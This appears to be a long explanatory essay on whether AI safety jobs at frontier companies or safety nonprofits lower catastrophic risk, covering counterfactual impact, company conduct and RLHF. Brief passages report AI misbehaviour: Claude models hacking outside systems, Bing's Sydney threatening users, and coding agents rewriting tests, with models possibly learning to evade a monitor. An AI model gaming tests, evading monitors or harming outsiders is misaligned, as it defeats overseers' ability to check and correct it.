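# How to judge whether your AI safety job reduces or adds to catastrophic risk

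## What it means for a job to be net positive

AI safety is the field that tries to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk is the probability that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Most people who take a safety job want to lower that probability, but their work may not do so. Many of these jobs are at the companies that build the most powerful AI, so an employee may be helping to create the same danger they are helping to contain. For almost any job, someone else might also have done the work.

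### The employers and the work

Frontier AI companies, the best known of which are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general AI models. Their researchers and engineers design a model, gather its training data and train it on very large numbers of specialised chips. Other staff sell the finished model, recruit employees and raise money, and the income pays for a stronger model.

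The companies also run safety teams. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists what these teams do. Some research how to make models do what people intend (alignment) or how models work inside (interpretability). Others write the rules for releasing new models safely, or keep thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to the guide, the overwhelming majority of company jobs, such as those in fundraising, marketing and HR, mostly make the company more successful and so bring powerful AI closer.

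A safety organisation is a nonprofit, government or academic body outside those companies whose purpose is to reduce risks from AI. METR and Apollo Research, both nonprofits, test models for dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute does research and policy work inside government. These organisations have no frontier model to sell, but they usually have less computing power than a company's own safety team and less access to the newest models.

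Capabilities work makes AI models more capable, whatever the motive for it. Safety work aims to make a catastrophe less likely, but it also counts as capabilities work if it makes models more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers widely regard it as an alignment technique because it makes models easier to control. It also made them more useful, and 80,000 Hours thinks it arguably sped up the whole field. A job's speed-up is how much it brings forward the arrival of more powerful AI. The job's direct effect on catastrophic risk is its safety gains minus the harm from its speed-up, before considering who else would have done the work.

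People disagree about how often safety work both reduces risk and speeds up AI. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an Effective Altruism Forum post arguing against joining an AI company, holds that a company will use its safety research to improve capabilities wherever the research is suited to that. Some research is much better suited than others. A method that makes models follow instructions has obvious commercial value, while better security for model weights does little to make the next model stronger. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers risk on balance even when it also accelerates AI, but its guide adds that people disagree sharply about which research does.

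### Why people who fear a catastrophe work for the companies

Safety researchers inside a company can use stronger models, more computing power and better experimental equipment, and can talk to the people whose systems they study. 80,000 Hours thinks this access often makes their work better, and that the work can lower risk even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. So judging whether a company is good for the world doesn't settle whether a particular job there is.

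A second reason is that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI, it may be better for a careful company to do it first. A careful company at the front can also set an example. After Anthropic published its "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, a document on developing and releasing models safely, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes this hope as the founders' sincere reason for starting Anthropic and much of his own reason for joining in 2024. He left in 2026, worried that once staff believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead starts to look like altruism and compromises on safety become easier to justify.

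Others doubt that leaving would change anything. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes safety researchers who feel caught between leaving the work to less conscientious people and possibly taking part in enormous harm.

These jobs also offer high pay, prestige, and skills and contacts that are useful in later jobs. A simple argument against taking them is that most work at these companies leaves everyone less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours considers it "pretty reasonable" to avoid work whose main effects include speeding up progress towards AI that could transform the world, but allows exceptions. Some people would allow no exceptions until someone has a plan for making such AI safe.

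### Compared with what?

A job is net positive if it lowers catastrophic risk overall compared with a stated alternative. Without that alternative, the phrase has no definite meaning. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* illustrates this with a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The injured person survives with permanent spinal damage, but the better-trained paramedics would have achieved a full recovery. The bystander saved a life compared with nobody helping, but caused a spinal injury compared with letting the paramedics treat the person.

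Jobs have the same structure, except that you would also have spent your time on something else. Suppose an engineer has two offers, one from the safety team of a frontier company and one from a small nonprofit that tests models. At the company, she would lower the probability of catastrophe by three in a million. The company's next candidate would lower it by two in a million in that job, but will work on something unrelated to AI if the engineer takes it. At the nonprofit, the engineer would lower the probability by two in a million, and the post will stay empty if she declines.

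| She takes the company job, compared with | Reduction in risk if she takes it | Reduction in risk in the alternative | Difference she makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company post left empty | 3 in a million | 0 | Risk falls by 3 in a million |
| The next candidate in the company post | 3 in a million | 2 in a million | Risk falls by 1 in a million |
| Herself at the nonprofit | 3 in a million, with the nonprofit post empty | 4 in a million: 2 from her, 2 from the next candidate at the company | Risk rises by 1 in a million |

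All three answers are correct. Her work at the company lowers the risk, and she does it better than the other candidate would, but the world would be slightly safer if she had gone to the nonprofit.

The comparison with an empty post gives the direct effect, which is probably what a manager has in mind when praising a team's impact. Two of the three are the replacement effect, the part of her direct effect that would have happened anyway because the next candidate would have filled the post. The comparison that matters for the engineer's decision is with the nonprofit, where she would otherwise work. It gives her counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what would have happened if she had not. A full estimate also includes displacement, which is what the person she beat to the job does elsewhere. Displacement is zero in the example because that person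 leaves the field. If that person had instead gone to the nonprofit and done as well there as she would have, the company job would have been better by one in a million.

The empty post is a realistic comparison for some jobs. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours retreated from its earlier emphasis on replacement, arguing that a skilled job often goes unfilled when someone turns it down because no suitable substitute is available. The nonprofit in the example is one such case. When this happens, there is no next candidate, so the first two rows of the table give the same answer.

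### One in a million

The figures in the example are small but meant to be realistic. A convenient unit for them is the microdoom, the field's term for a one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe. A job that averts one microdoom lowers the risk by 0.000001 in absolute terms, for example from 10 per cent to 9.9999 per cent. This is easy to confuse with a reduction of one millionth of the 10 per cent risk, which would be ten times smaller.

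Single careers come out at about this size mostly because the total benefit is divided among many people. Suppose that all the safety work in the world lowers catastrophic risk by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms. About 1,100 people did such work full-time in 2025. If we round that to 1,000, each person averts an average of ten microdooms over a whole career. But in research, a few people may do most of the good. If a tenth of them account for nine tenths of the benefit, those hundred people avert 90 microdooms each and the other nine hundred avert about 1.1 each.

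A newcomer probably adds even less, because the people already in the field have taken up the most promising problems. The replacement effect lowers the figure further, as does the fact that any one job fills only part of a career. For an ordinary post, one microdoom or some fraction of one seems a sensible starting estimate, with much larger figures for a few unusual people. The one percentage point is an assumption, because nobody has measured how much the field reduces the risk. For a reader who thinks the field could reduce it by ten points, all these estimates would be ten times larger.

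Each person's share of a harm also shrinks when many people contribute to it. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who argued that safety-minded people can sometimes take capabilities jobs. The adviser noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase that number by about one six-thousandth. The adviser said the argument doesn't apply to big actors such as whole companies. It is also weaker for someone joining a team that trains a leading model, because such a team is far smaller than the field and has much more influence on its pace.

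Even one microdoom is a large effect for one person to have. With eight billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. A researcher will never be able to observe whether her career averted a microdoom, added one, or did neither. But the unit lets you measure safety gains, speed-ups and replacement effects on the same scale, so you can subtract the microdooms a job adds from those it averts.

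### Why the question became public in autumn 2026

People in the field had argued about these jobs for years before the wider public took notice. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had researched model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) counted over 115 million views of his post within days and reported that he had left two months before his equity would have vested. Geoffrey Hinton had quit Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same risks, and Ilya Sutskever had left OpenAI in 2024, but Fortune (2026) noted that neither departure had quite this effect. One reason may be that colleagues who were staying agreed with Coxon in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science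 at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, add that the heads of the companies contributed to the surge of attention by calling for a slowdown themselves.

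In much of the argument that followed, people were making different comparisons. The safety researchers whom Benton describes compare themselves with the less conscientious people who would replace them. By Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff think no rival would act as responsibly, which compares Anthropic in the lead with another company in the lead. Zarkesh left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence, which compares the world with one without Anthropic. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, compared staying with taking the best other job. He granted that staff have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources, but told them that nonprofits like his own LawZero lack time and people like them. His claim should be checked because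 he is recruiting, but that isn't a reason to dismiss it. A person could agree with all of these people at once, believing that they are better than their replacement, that Anthropic is a better leader than a rival, that the world would be better still without Anthropic, and that it would be best of all for them to work somewhere else.

### The steps of an estimate

Someone weighing a particular job can take the matter in this order.

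1. Judge the employer. Does the organisation as a whole raise or lower catastrophic risk, and compared with what?
2. Trace what the role itself adds, in safety gains and in speed-up.
3. Work out the replacement: who would fill the post if you declined it, how well they would do the work, and where they will go if you accept.
4. Consider your influence on the employer, and whether you would change its conduct more by staying or by leaving.
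5. Combine the estimates into one total, in microdooms, against your best other job.
6. Ask whether a favourable total makes the job permissible. Some people think it wrong to do harmful work yourself even if the harm would happen anyway.
7. Check the result for bias. Anyone estimating the worth of their own job has a conflict of interest, a stake (in money or otherwise) that gives them a reason to prefer one answer to a question they are meant to judge impartially. They are also prone to motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Bengio admits to years of it, and Zarkesh did not see the extent of his own until he had left.

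## Judging what the employer as a whole does to the risk

You can judge an employer by comparing how likely the AI industry is to cause a catastrophe with it and without it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies this test to his own company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that Anthropic was founded on the idea that a company that built AI carefully could make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist.

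To imagine the industry without a company, you have to estimate where its people and money would have gone. If Anthropic had never existed, some of its researchers would probably be at OpenAI or Google, making those companies faster and perhaps more careful. Others would be at universities and nonprofits. Investors would have put some of their money into rivals, and customers would have bought from them. So Anthropic has probably sped up AI development less than you would guess from its models, and contributed less to safety research than you would guess from its list of publications.

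The answer also depends on when you imagine removing the company. Removing Anthropic in 2021, when its founders left OpenAI, tests whether they were right to start it, while removing it tomorrow tests whether the world is better off if it carries on. The answers can differ, because a company might have done great harm by intensifying a race that would now continue without it. Someone choosing a job needs the second answer, since turning down an offer can't undo what the company has already done. The company's history still helps to predict what it will do next.

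### How a frontier company changes the risk

The main harm an AI company does is speeding up AI development. Part of the speed-up comes from the company's own models, and this part is now fairly small for any one company. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. So if the leader vanished, a rival would reach the same point within months.

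The rest comes from racing, in which each company hurries and takes less care because another might get there first. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could easily be the larger one. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, which is AI building better AI. He also thinks Anthropic has sped up Chinese developers, who train their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). He gives no figures for either claim.

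Most of the benefit Amodei hopes for would come from rivals copying good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. There is some evidence that rivals do copy. They wrote their own versions of Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) traces how policies of this kind fed into California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same within hours.

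Amodei admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company that races to superintelligence to set a good example also induces its rivals to race. Whether setting the example justifies this depends on how good the example is, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate.

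Copying also needs rivals who are willing to listen. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) summarises the later part of Zarkesh's letter, where he writes that it is hard to lead by example once you have alienated the people you hoped to influence. A rival can also set a good example. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and are among the most closely guarded numbers in the industry. By Zarkesh's account, it did so without any assurance that its competitors would do the same.

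A company can also lower the risk by publishing safety research that others use. Much of this benefit fails the with-and-without test, because many of the same researchers would have published elsewhere. Research that needs a leading model is the most likely to be lost without the company.

The same goes for some evidence of danger. Outsiders can't study a model that only its developer has, and they can't see how customers try to misuse it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to critics in which Amodei mentions worrying results from trials of how much Anthropic's models help with biology. He also mentions possible attempts to use the models for bioweapons, which the company blocked. A warning like this is more believable from a company that loses sales by giving it, but the company also has a reason to play such evidence down. After Claude models hacked outsiders'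 systems, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cause was best understood as a misconfiguration, not as misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter.

Finally, an employer can lower or raise the risk by lobbying. A leading developer that asks for regulation can get laws that slow its rivals as well as itself, which private caution would not achieve. It can also use its reputation to get weaker laws than legislators would otherwise have passed.

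### Carlsmith's case for Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after nearly seven years and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. When he published his reasons for the move, he conceded a great deal. He put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that in a wiser and better coordinated world nobody would allow any of these companies to try.

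He still judged that Anthropic would do more good than harm, averaged over the ways things might go. He argued that frontier companies are well placed to do certain valuable things and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It could model good practice for the industry, do alignment research on the strongest models and share it freely, and show the public examples of frightening AI behaviour. It could also support the right regulations and pauses, and at the right moment put large numbers of AI systems to work on alignment research. He thought this value outweighed the harm Anthropic adds through racing, speeding up AI progress and risky releases. He also felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic than with it.

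Carlsmith was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He warned that the comparison can mislead people who forget to ask what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, especially since the company has hired so much of the safety field's talent. He also distrusted any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. This second reservation weakens the argument considerably. Anthropic can afford to publish research, but pausing, or raising an alarm that frightens customers and investors, may be very expensive, and these are the actions on his list that could matter most.

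The most common defence of Anthropic, simpler than Carlsmith's, is that it's better for the most careful company to build superintelligence first. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argues that stopping unilaterally is a bad bet if, for illustration, things go well 80 per cent of the time when the careful company builds it and 60 per cent when anyone else does.

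These numbers leave out the chance that the careful company gets there first and the effect of its presence on everyone else. If it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, its presence cuts the probability of catastrophe from 40 per cent to about 33. If the extra racing it causes adds seven points to the risk whoever wins, that cancels the benefit. But if rivals copy enough of its standards to bring their own risk down to 35 per cent, the company could add nearly ten points through racing and still leave the world safer. So two people can agree that Anthropic is the most careful developer and disagree about whether it makes a catastrophe more likely, because they may disagree about how much it speeds up the race and how much its rivals learn from it.

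Carlsmith did not think the answer settles whether to work there. As a first approximation, a new employee adds a little to whatever the company is already doing, so if the company is harmful, that is a reason to expect the job to be harmful too. But a person's own work can do good even at a harmful company. He knew safety researchers at institutions he considered much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative, and thought they were right to be there. The judgment about the employer is therefore a starting assumption about the job. It matters most for roles that advance the company's general business and least for roles with a distinct purpose.

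### The case against

Zarkesh, who did reinforcement learning research at Anthropic and later led an internal infrastructure team, finds the company's net impact hard to justify. His letter is most useful for its account of how a company comes to misjudge that impact. Anthropic pushes the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. The more charitably it views its competitors, the harder it is to defend its own acceleration on safety grounds, so it has an incentive to think badly of them, especially Altman and OpenAI. Zarkesh believes this attitude, along with a hawkish view of China, has hampered the cooperation that a slowdown would require.

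If he is right, Anthropic's low opinion of its rivals is weak evidence about them. It is still some evidence, since people with an incentive to believe something are sometimes correct, and IT之家 quotes Zarkesh as saying he understands the historical reasons for the distrust. But an outsider running the test should judge how careful the rivals are by what they do, not by what Anthropic thinks of them.

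Other critics begin with what Anthropic's founders did before they started the company. Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he argued that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that it would have a lead over less careful developers. Colleagues who favored gradual growth lost the argument. In January 2020, a group that included most of Anthropic's future founders published the "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and size. This was useful science, but competitors could also learn from it where to invest. GPT-3 TOOK on wider attention that June, when OpenAI opened it to outside developers and researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies noticed it.

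The founders defended themselves by saying that someone else would soon have done the same, but Hao's reporting casts doubt on that. Google had invented the underlying design, but its leaders did not commit to very large language models until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher also told Hao that no team in China could have raised the money without a working example.

All of this happened at OpenAI, so it can't count as an effect of Anthropic. GPT-3 would exist even if Anthropic had not been founded in 2021. The history does affect how far to trust the argument that "we must get ahead so that we can be careful", because the same people had already used it once, and the lead they gained did not last. The history also weakens the general claim that if one company declines to build something, another will build it just as soon.

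A much broader group criticised Anthropic in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and released it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using safety as a brand, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center's own newsletter, counts more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Nobel, Turing and Fields laureates.

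The number of people who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) is weak evidence of Anthropic's net effect. As Constantin points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI, and they include accelerationists, who want it built as fast as possible. A few, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, help to run AI companies themselves. The statement is also about the gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its behaviour, not about what the industry would look like without the company. Someone could sign it and still believe that removing Anthropic would make things worse. The statement's specific charges are more useful than its conclusion because an outsider can check them.

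### What Anthropic said it would do, and what it did

Zarkesh describes three stages in the company's strategy. At first its leaders were unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then they aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Over time they came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

The company's recent conduct fits the last stage. Mowshowitz reproduces a list that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin drew up in October 2026. It includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the fact that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei answered that this was ordinary business and predated his call in September for the industry to slow down. He also said he had learned repeatedly that the race to the top is far more effective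 from the frontier. That may be an honest lesson, but some people may have joined because Anthropic would not push the frontier, and the company later changed its position. A new recruit should allow for another such change.

The clearest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it couldn't keep the risk at an acceptable level. Version 3.0 of its scaling policy instead promised safety roadmaps, and reports on risk every three to six months. According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition. Anthropic gives a second reason in the policy itself, saying that it can't yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a danger threshold, or which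 precautions would then be enough.

Anthropic did not technically break a promise, because the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers weren't keeping similar commitments. But many people outside the company had understood it as binding, and an employee who pushed for the change has accepted that the company was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as basically giving up on hard commitments, though he credits the company with admitting this openly instead of breaking them silently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through four more versions by July. A policy that the company can revise every month or two describes its current intentions, but can't do much to hold it back when competition is fierce, which is when a pause would matter.

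Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. Amodei says that the company played a key role in passing SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when supporting regulation was politically perilous, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In October 2026, however, someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. The bill would have overridden much state law, and Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no bill. The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and left out much that the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. By the end of November he was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, with states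 free to go further.

Also in November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Zarkesh, who had already left Anthropic, gives the company a great deal of credit for the delay and for moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

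A six-week pause at one company slows the frontier by at most six weeks, and by less if a rival uses the time to pull ahead. Outsiders also can't easily confirm that the pause is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished training some models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would be egregious and that someone inside would expose it. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the measures a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Amodei still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

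Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a more demanding standard. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he isn't confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to force them into it. By this standard, the November measures and the work on SB 53 count in Anthropic's favour, while the draft bill counts against it.

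On the evidence so far, removing Anthropic tomorrow would probably slow frontier AI development by months at most. It would also remove the developer that has lately given up the most for safety, though Zarkesh may be right that Anthropic's distrust of rivals hinders a larger slowdown. Carlsmith's verdict is therefore reasonable for removing Anthropic tomorrow. It is much harder to defend for removing the company in 2021, because Anthropic has since spent years adding to the pressure on everyone else. Neither verdict deserves much confidence, and a reader who thinks racing matters more than standards will reasonably reach the opposite one.

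### Which signs to trust

A public sign is informative if a company that cared only about profit would not have given it, and if outsiders can check it. Most of what companies publish about safety fails at least one of these conditions.

| Public sign | What it costs the company | How much it tells you |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and mission statements about danger | Very little, and they attract staff | Little |
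| A voluntary policy the company can rewrite | Nothing until the policy gets in the way | Little, until you see what the company does when it is inconvenient |
| Support for a law that would bind the company | Some of its future freedom | A lot, if you can read the actual bill it supports |
| Holding back a model, or delaying its training | Revenue, or part of its lead | A lot, if outsiders can rule out other reasons for the delay |
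| Publishing secrets or its own failures | Help to rivals and critics | A lot |
| The share of staff and computing power that goes to safety | Slower progress on products | A lot, if the company gives figures and someone outside checks them |

An employer can have mixed motives even when it makes a real sacrifice for safety. Zarkesh calls OpenAI's release of its perplexity losses a true olive branch, but adds that OpenAI may expect to benefit from any slowdown based on that measure. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made large sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases it was forced to by other considerations, not always visible to the public. The fact that an employer has respected safety researchers on staff is also poor evidence of its effect on risk. Carlsmith joined Anthropic while disagreeing with parts of its record, and said so partly because he expected people to read his joining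 as an endorsement.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI does much worse on this test if you include its past effects. GPT-3 and then ChatGPT set off the investment boom at Google, at Meta and in China. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, far more than anyone could plausibly attribute to a single company's models today. If OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Anthropic and Google would continue at close to the present pace, so OpenAI may speed up future progress no more than Anthropic does.

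The companies differ in how likely they are to do the valuable things on Carlsmith's list. According to Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, Coxon wrote in his resignation letter that many OpenAI staff have not yet grasped the scale of the danger, while Anthropic's staff understand it well and feel trapped by it. That is one person's impression, though he had worked at both companies. It suggests that fewer people at OpenAI would press for a costly safety measure. OpenAI's recent disclosure and its quick agreement to let in outside evaluators are evidence in its favor.

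Google would have money, chips and researchers without Google DeepMind, so removing the laboratory would change less. It is hard to argue that Google started the present race, because it held back on large language models until ChatGPT appeared, although OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind as their original rival. DeepMind has produced a good share of published interpretability research. It probably adds less to the risk than OpenAI does, and also does less to reduce it. For a job there, what the role involves matters more than the overall judgement of the employer.

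### Safety organisations can add to the risk too

The with-and-without test shows several ways a safety organisation can do harm, though people tend to assume that the worst it can do is waste money.

An outside evaluator can lend a developer credibility. METR examined one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 and, according to Mowshowitz, questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. If that judgement is correct, the public learns something true from people with no product to sell, but if it is wrong, their independence makes the false reassurance more convincing than the company's own word, and regulators may relax. The same problem arises when an outside body helps to design a voluntary commitment. METR has suggested wording for clauses that release a company from its promises if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. Such clauses can be sensible, but a reader who sees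 only the headline promise will think it firmer than it is.

A safety organisation can also supply AI companies with people. The wider safety community recommended engineers to Anthropic from the beginning, and wealthy allies invested in it, so they share some of the credit or blame for its overall effect. A training programme should therefore count where its graduates go and what they work on, not only how many enter the field. Safety researchers can also carry capabilities ideas between companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research on OpenAI's safety team, moved to DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo there on the benefits of scaling up language models. After GPT-3 came out, DeepMind put more resources into that work.

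An employer can also add to the risk by publishing its work. When a nonprofit releases a test of dangerous abilities, developers can train their next model to score well on it. This matters most for tests of generally useful skills such as programming or research, and much less for a study of how to keep thieves from copying a model.

Finally, a campaign can target the wrong company. The Center for AI Safety aimed its statement at Anthropic because, unlike its rivals, Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. If the statement makes every developer more careful about its claims, or builds support for regulation, it lowers the risk. If it mostly sends customers and recruits to a company that never made any safety promises, it could raise the risk, and it would teach other companies that making such promises invites attack.

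## Tracing what the role itself adds: safety gains and faster AI

Whatever you conclude about an employer, you still have to work out what the particular job adds. You can do this by tracing the steps from a person's ordinary weekly work to a change in catastrophic risk, once for the safety gain and once for the speed-up in AI.

### Two chains from one week's work

Suppose an engineer at a frontier company spends a week on a monitor that catches an AI coding agent when it cheats, for example by rewriting the tests that its code has to pass. Her week lowers the risk if all of these things happen:

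1. The monitor catches cheating that people would have missed.
2. The team that trains the model reads the alerts and changes the training.
3. The new training makes the model honest, and doesn't just teach it to cheat where the monitor can't see.
4. The honesty carries over to later and far more capable models.
5. One of those models would otherwise have helped to cause a catastrophe.

The same week speeds up AI by another route:

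1. An agent that cheats less writes more code that works.
2. Customers pay more for it, and the company's own researchers get more done with it.
3. The extra money and time bring the next model forward.
4. Rivals hurry to keep up.
5. Everyone has less time to prepare for dangerous models.

If each step towards safety has an even chance of happening once the previous one has, the whole chain succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. The steps towards faster AI are much likelier, because they are what normally happens when a product improves, but the engineer's share is tiny because thousands of other people are also speeding AI up. So a job like hers will almost certainly do a little harm, with a small chance of doing a lot of good. Someone who makes a single guess at the net effect can easily overlook one of these.

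Writing the steps down also shows the engineer what to find out. Step 3 of the safety chain looks doubtful, so she could ask whether anyone checks the retrained model with a second monitor that wasn't used in training. Some choices change one effect much more than the other. For example, if the company uses her monitor only to decide whether to release a model, and never to train it, most of the speed-up disappears and the model isn't inadvertently trained to evade the monitor.

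Whether speeding up AI adds to risk is open to dispute. 80,000 Hours describes a counterargument called the hardware overhang: if developers hold back while the world's supply of chips keeps growing, they may later leap ahead all at once, leaving researchers less time with models that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet do much damage. OpenAI has defended early development on similar grounds, though Altman's efforts to expand the supply of chips make its use of the argument less convincing. In the 2023 version of its guide, 80,000 Hours guessed that losing time to prepare matters more than the overhang. That seems right for most jobs, but the overhang is still a reason to count a week of speed-up as somewhat less than a week of lost preparation.

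### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case of safety work that also sped up AI. A language model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use. Given a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF usually starts by training the model on good answers that people have written. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and people pick the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the standard version, only the difference between two scores matters:

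Probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time. If one scores a point higher, they should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model until it writes answers that score highly. The reward model only imitates human judgement, so enough optimisation for its score will produce bad answers that score highly. To guard against this, a penalty keeps the adjusted model's writing from drifting too far from the original's.

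Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Nobody can write down a formula for what people want, so he thought the simplest plausible way to align a model was to train it on people's judgements of its behaviour. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't judge everything a very capable model does, and a model might behave well only until it had the chance to misbehave. But he wanted the basic version working so that researchers could study those failures and try fixes, such as having AI systems help the human judges. Most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He first considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would make a more compelling demonstration.

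OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users by January. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Christiano's post appeared, credited RLHF with most of that success, because he saw it as the only substantial difference from GPT-3. He guessed ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that RLHF mattered less than the chat window, easy access, and the public not having noticed how good the models already were. He thought training on well-written example conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

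Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was a rough test of this. In February 2023, it insulted and threatened some of its users. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it on examples, without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method after RLHF produced something no company could sell. Others blamed poor training data. The comparison would be good evidence for Habryka's view if the guess about Microsoft's method was right.

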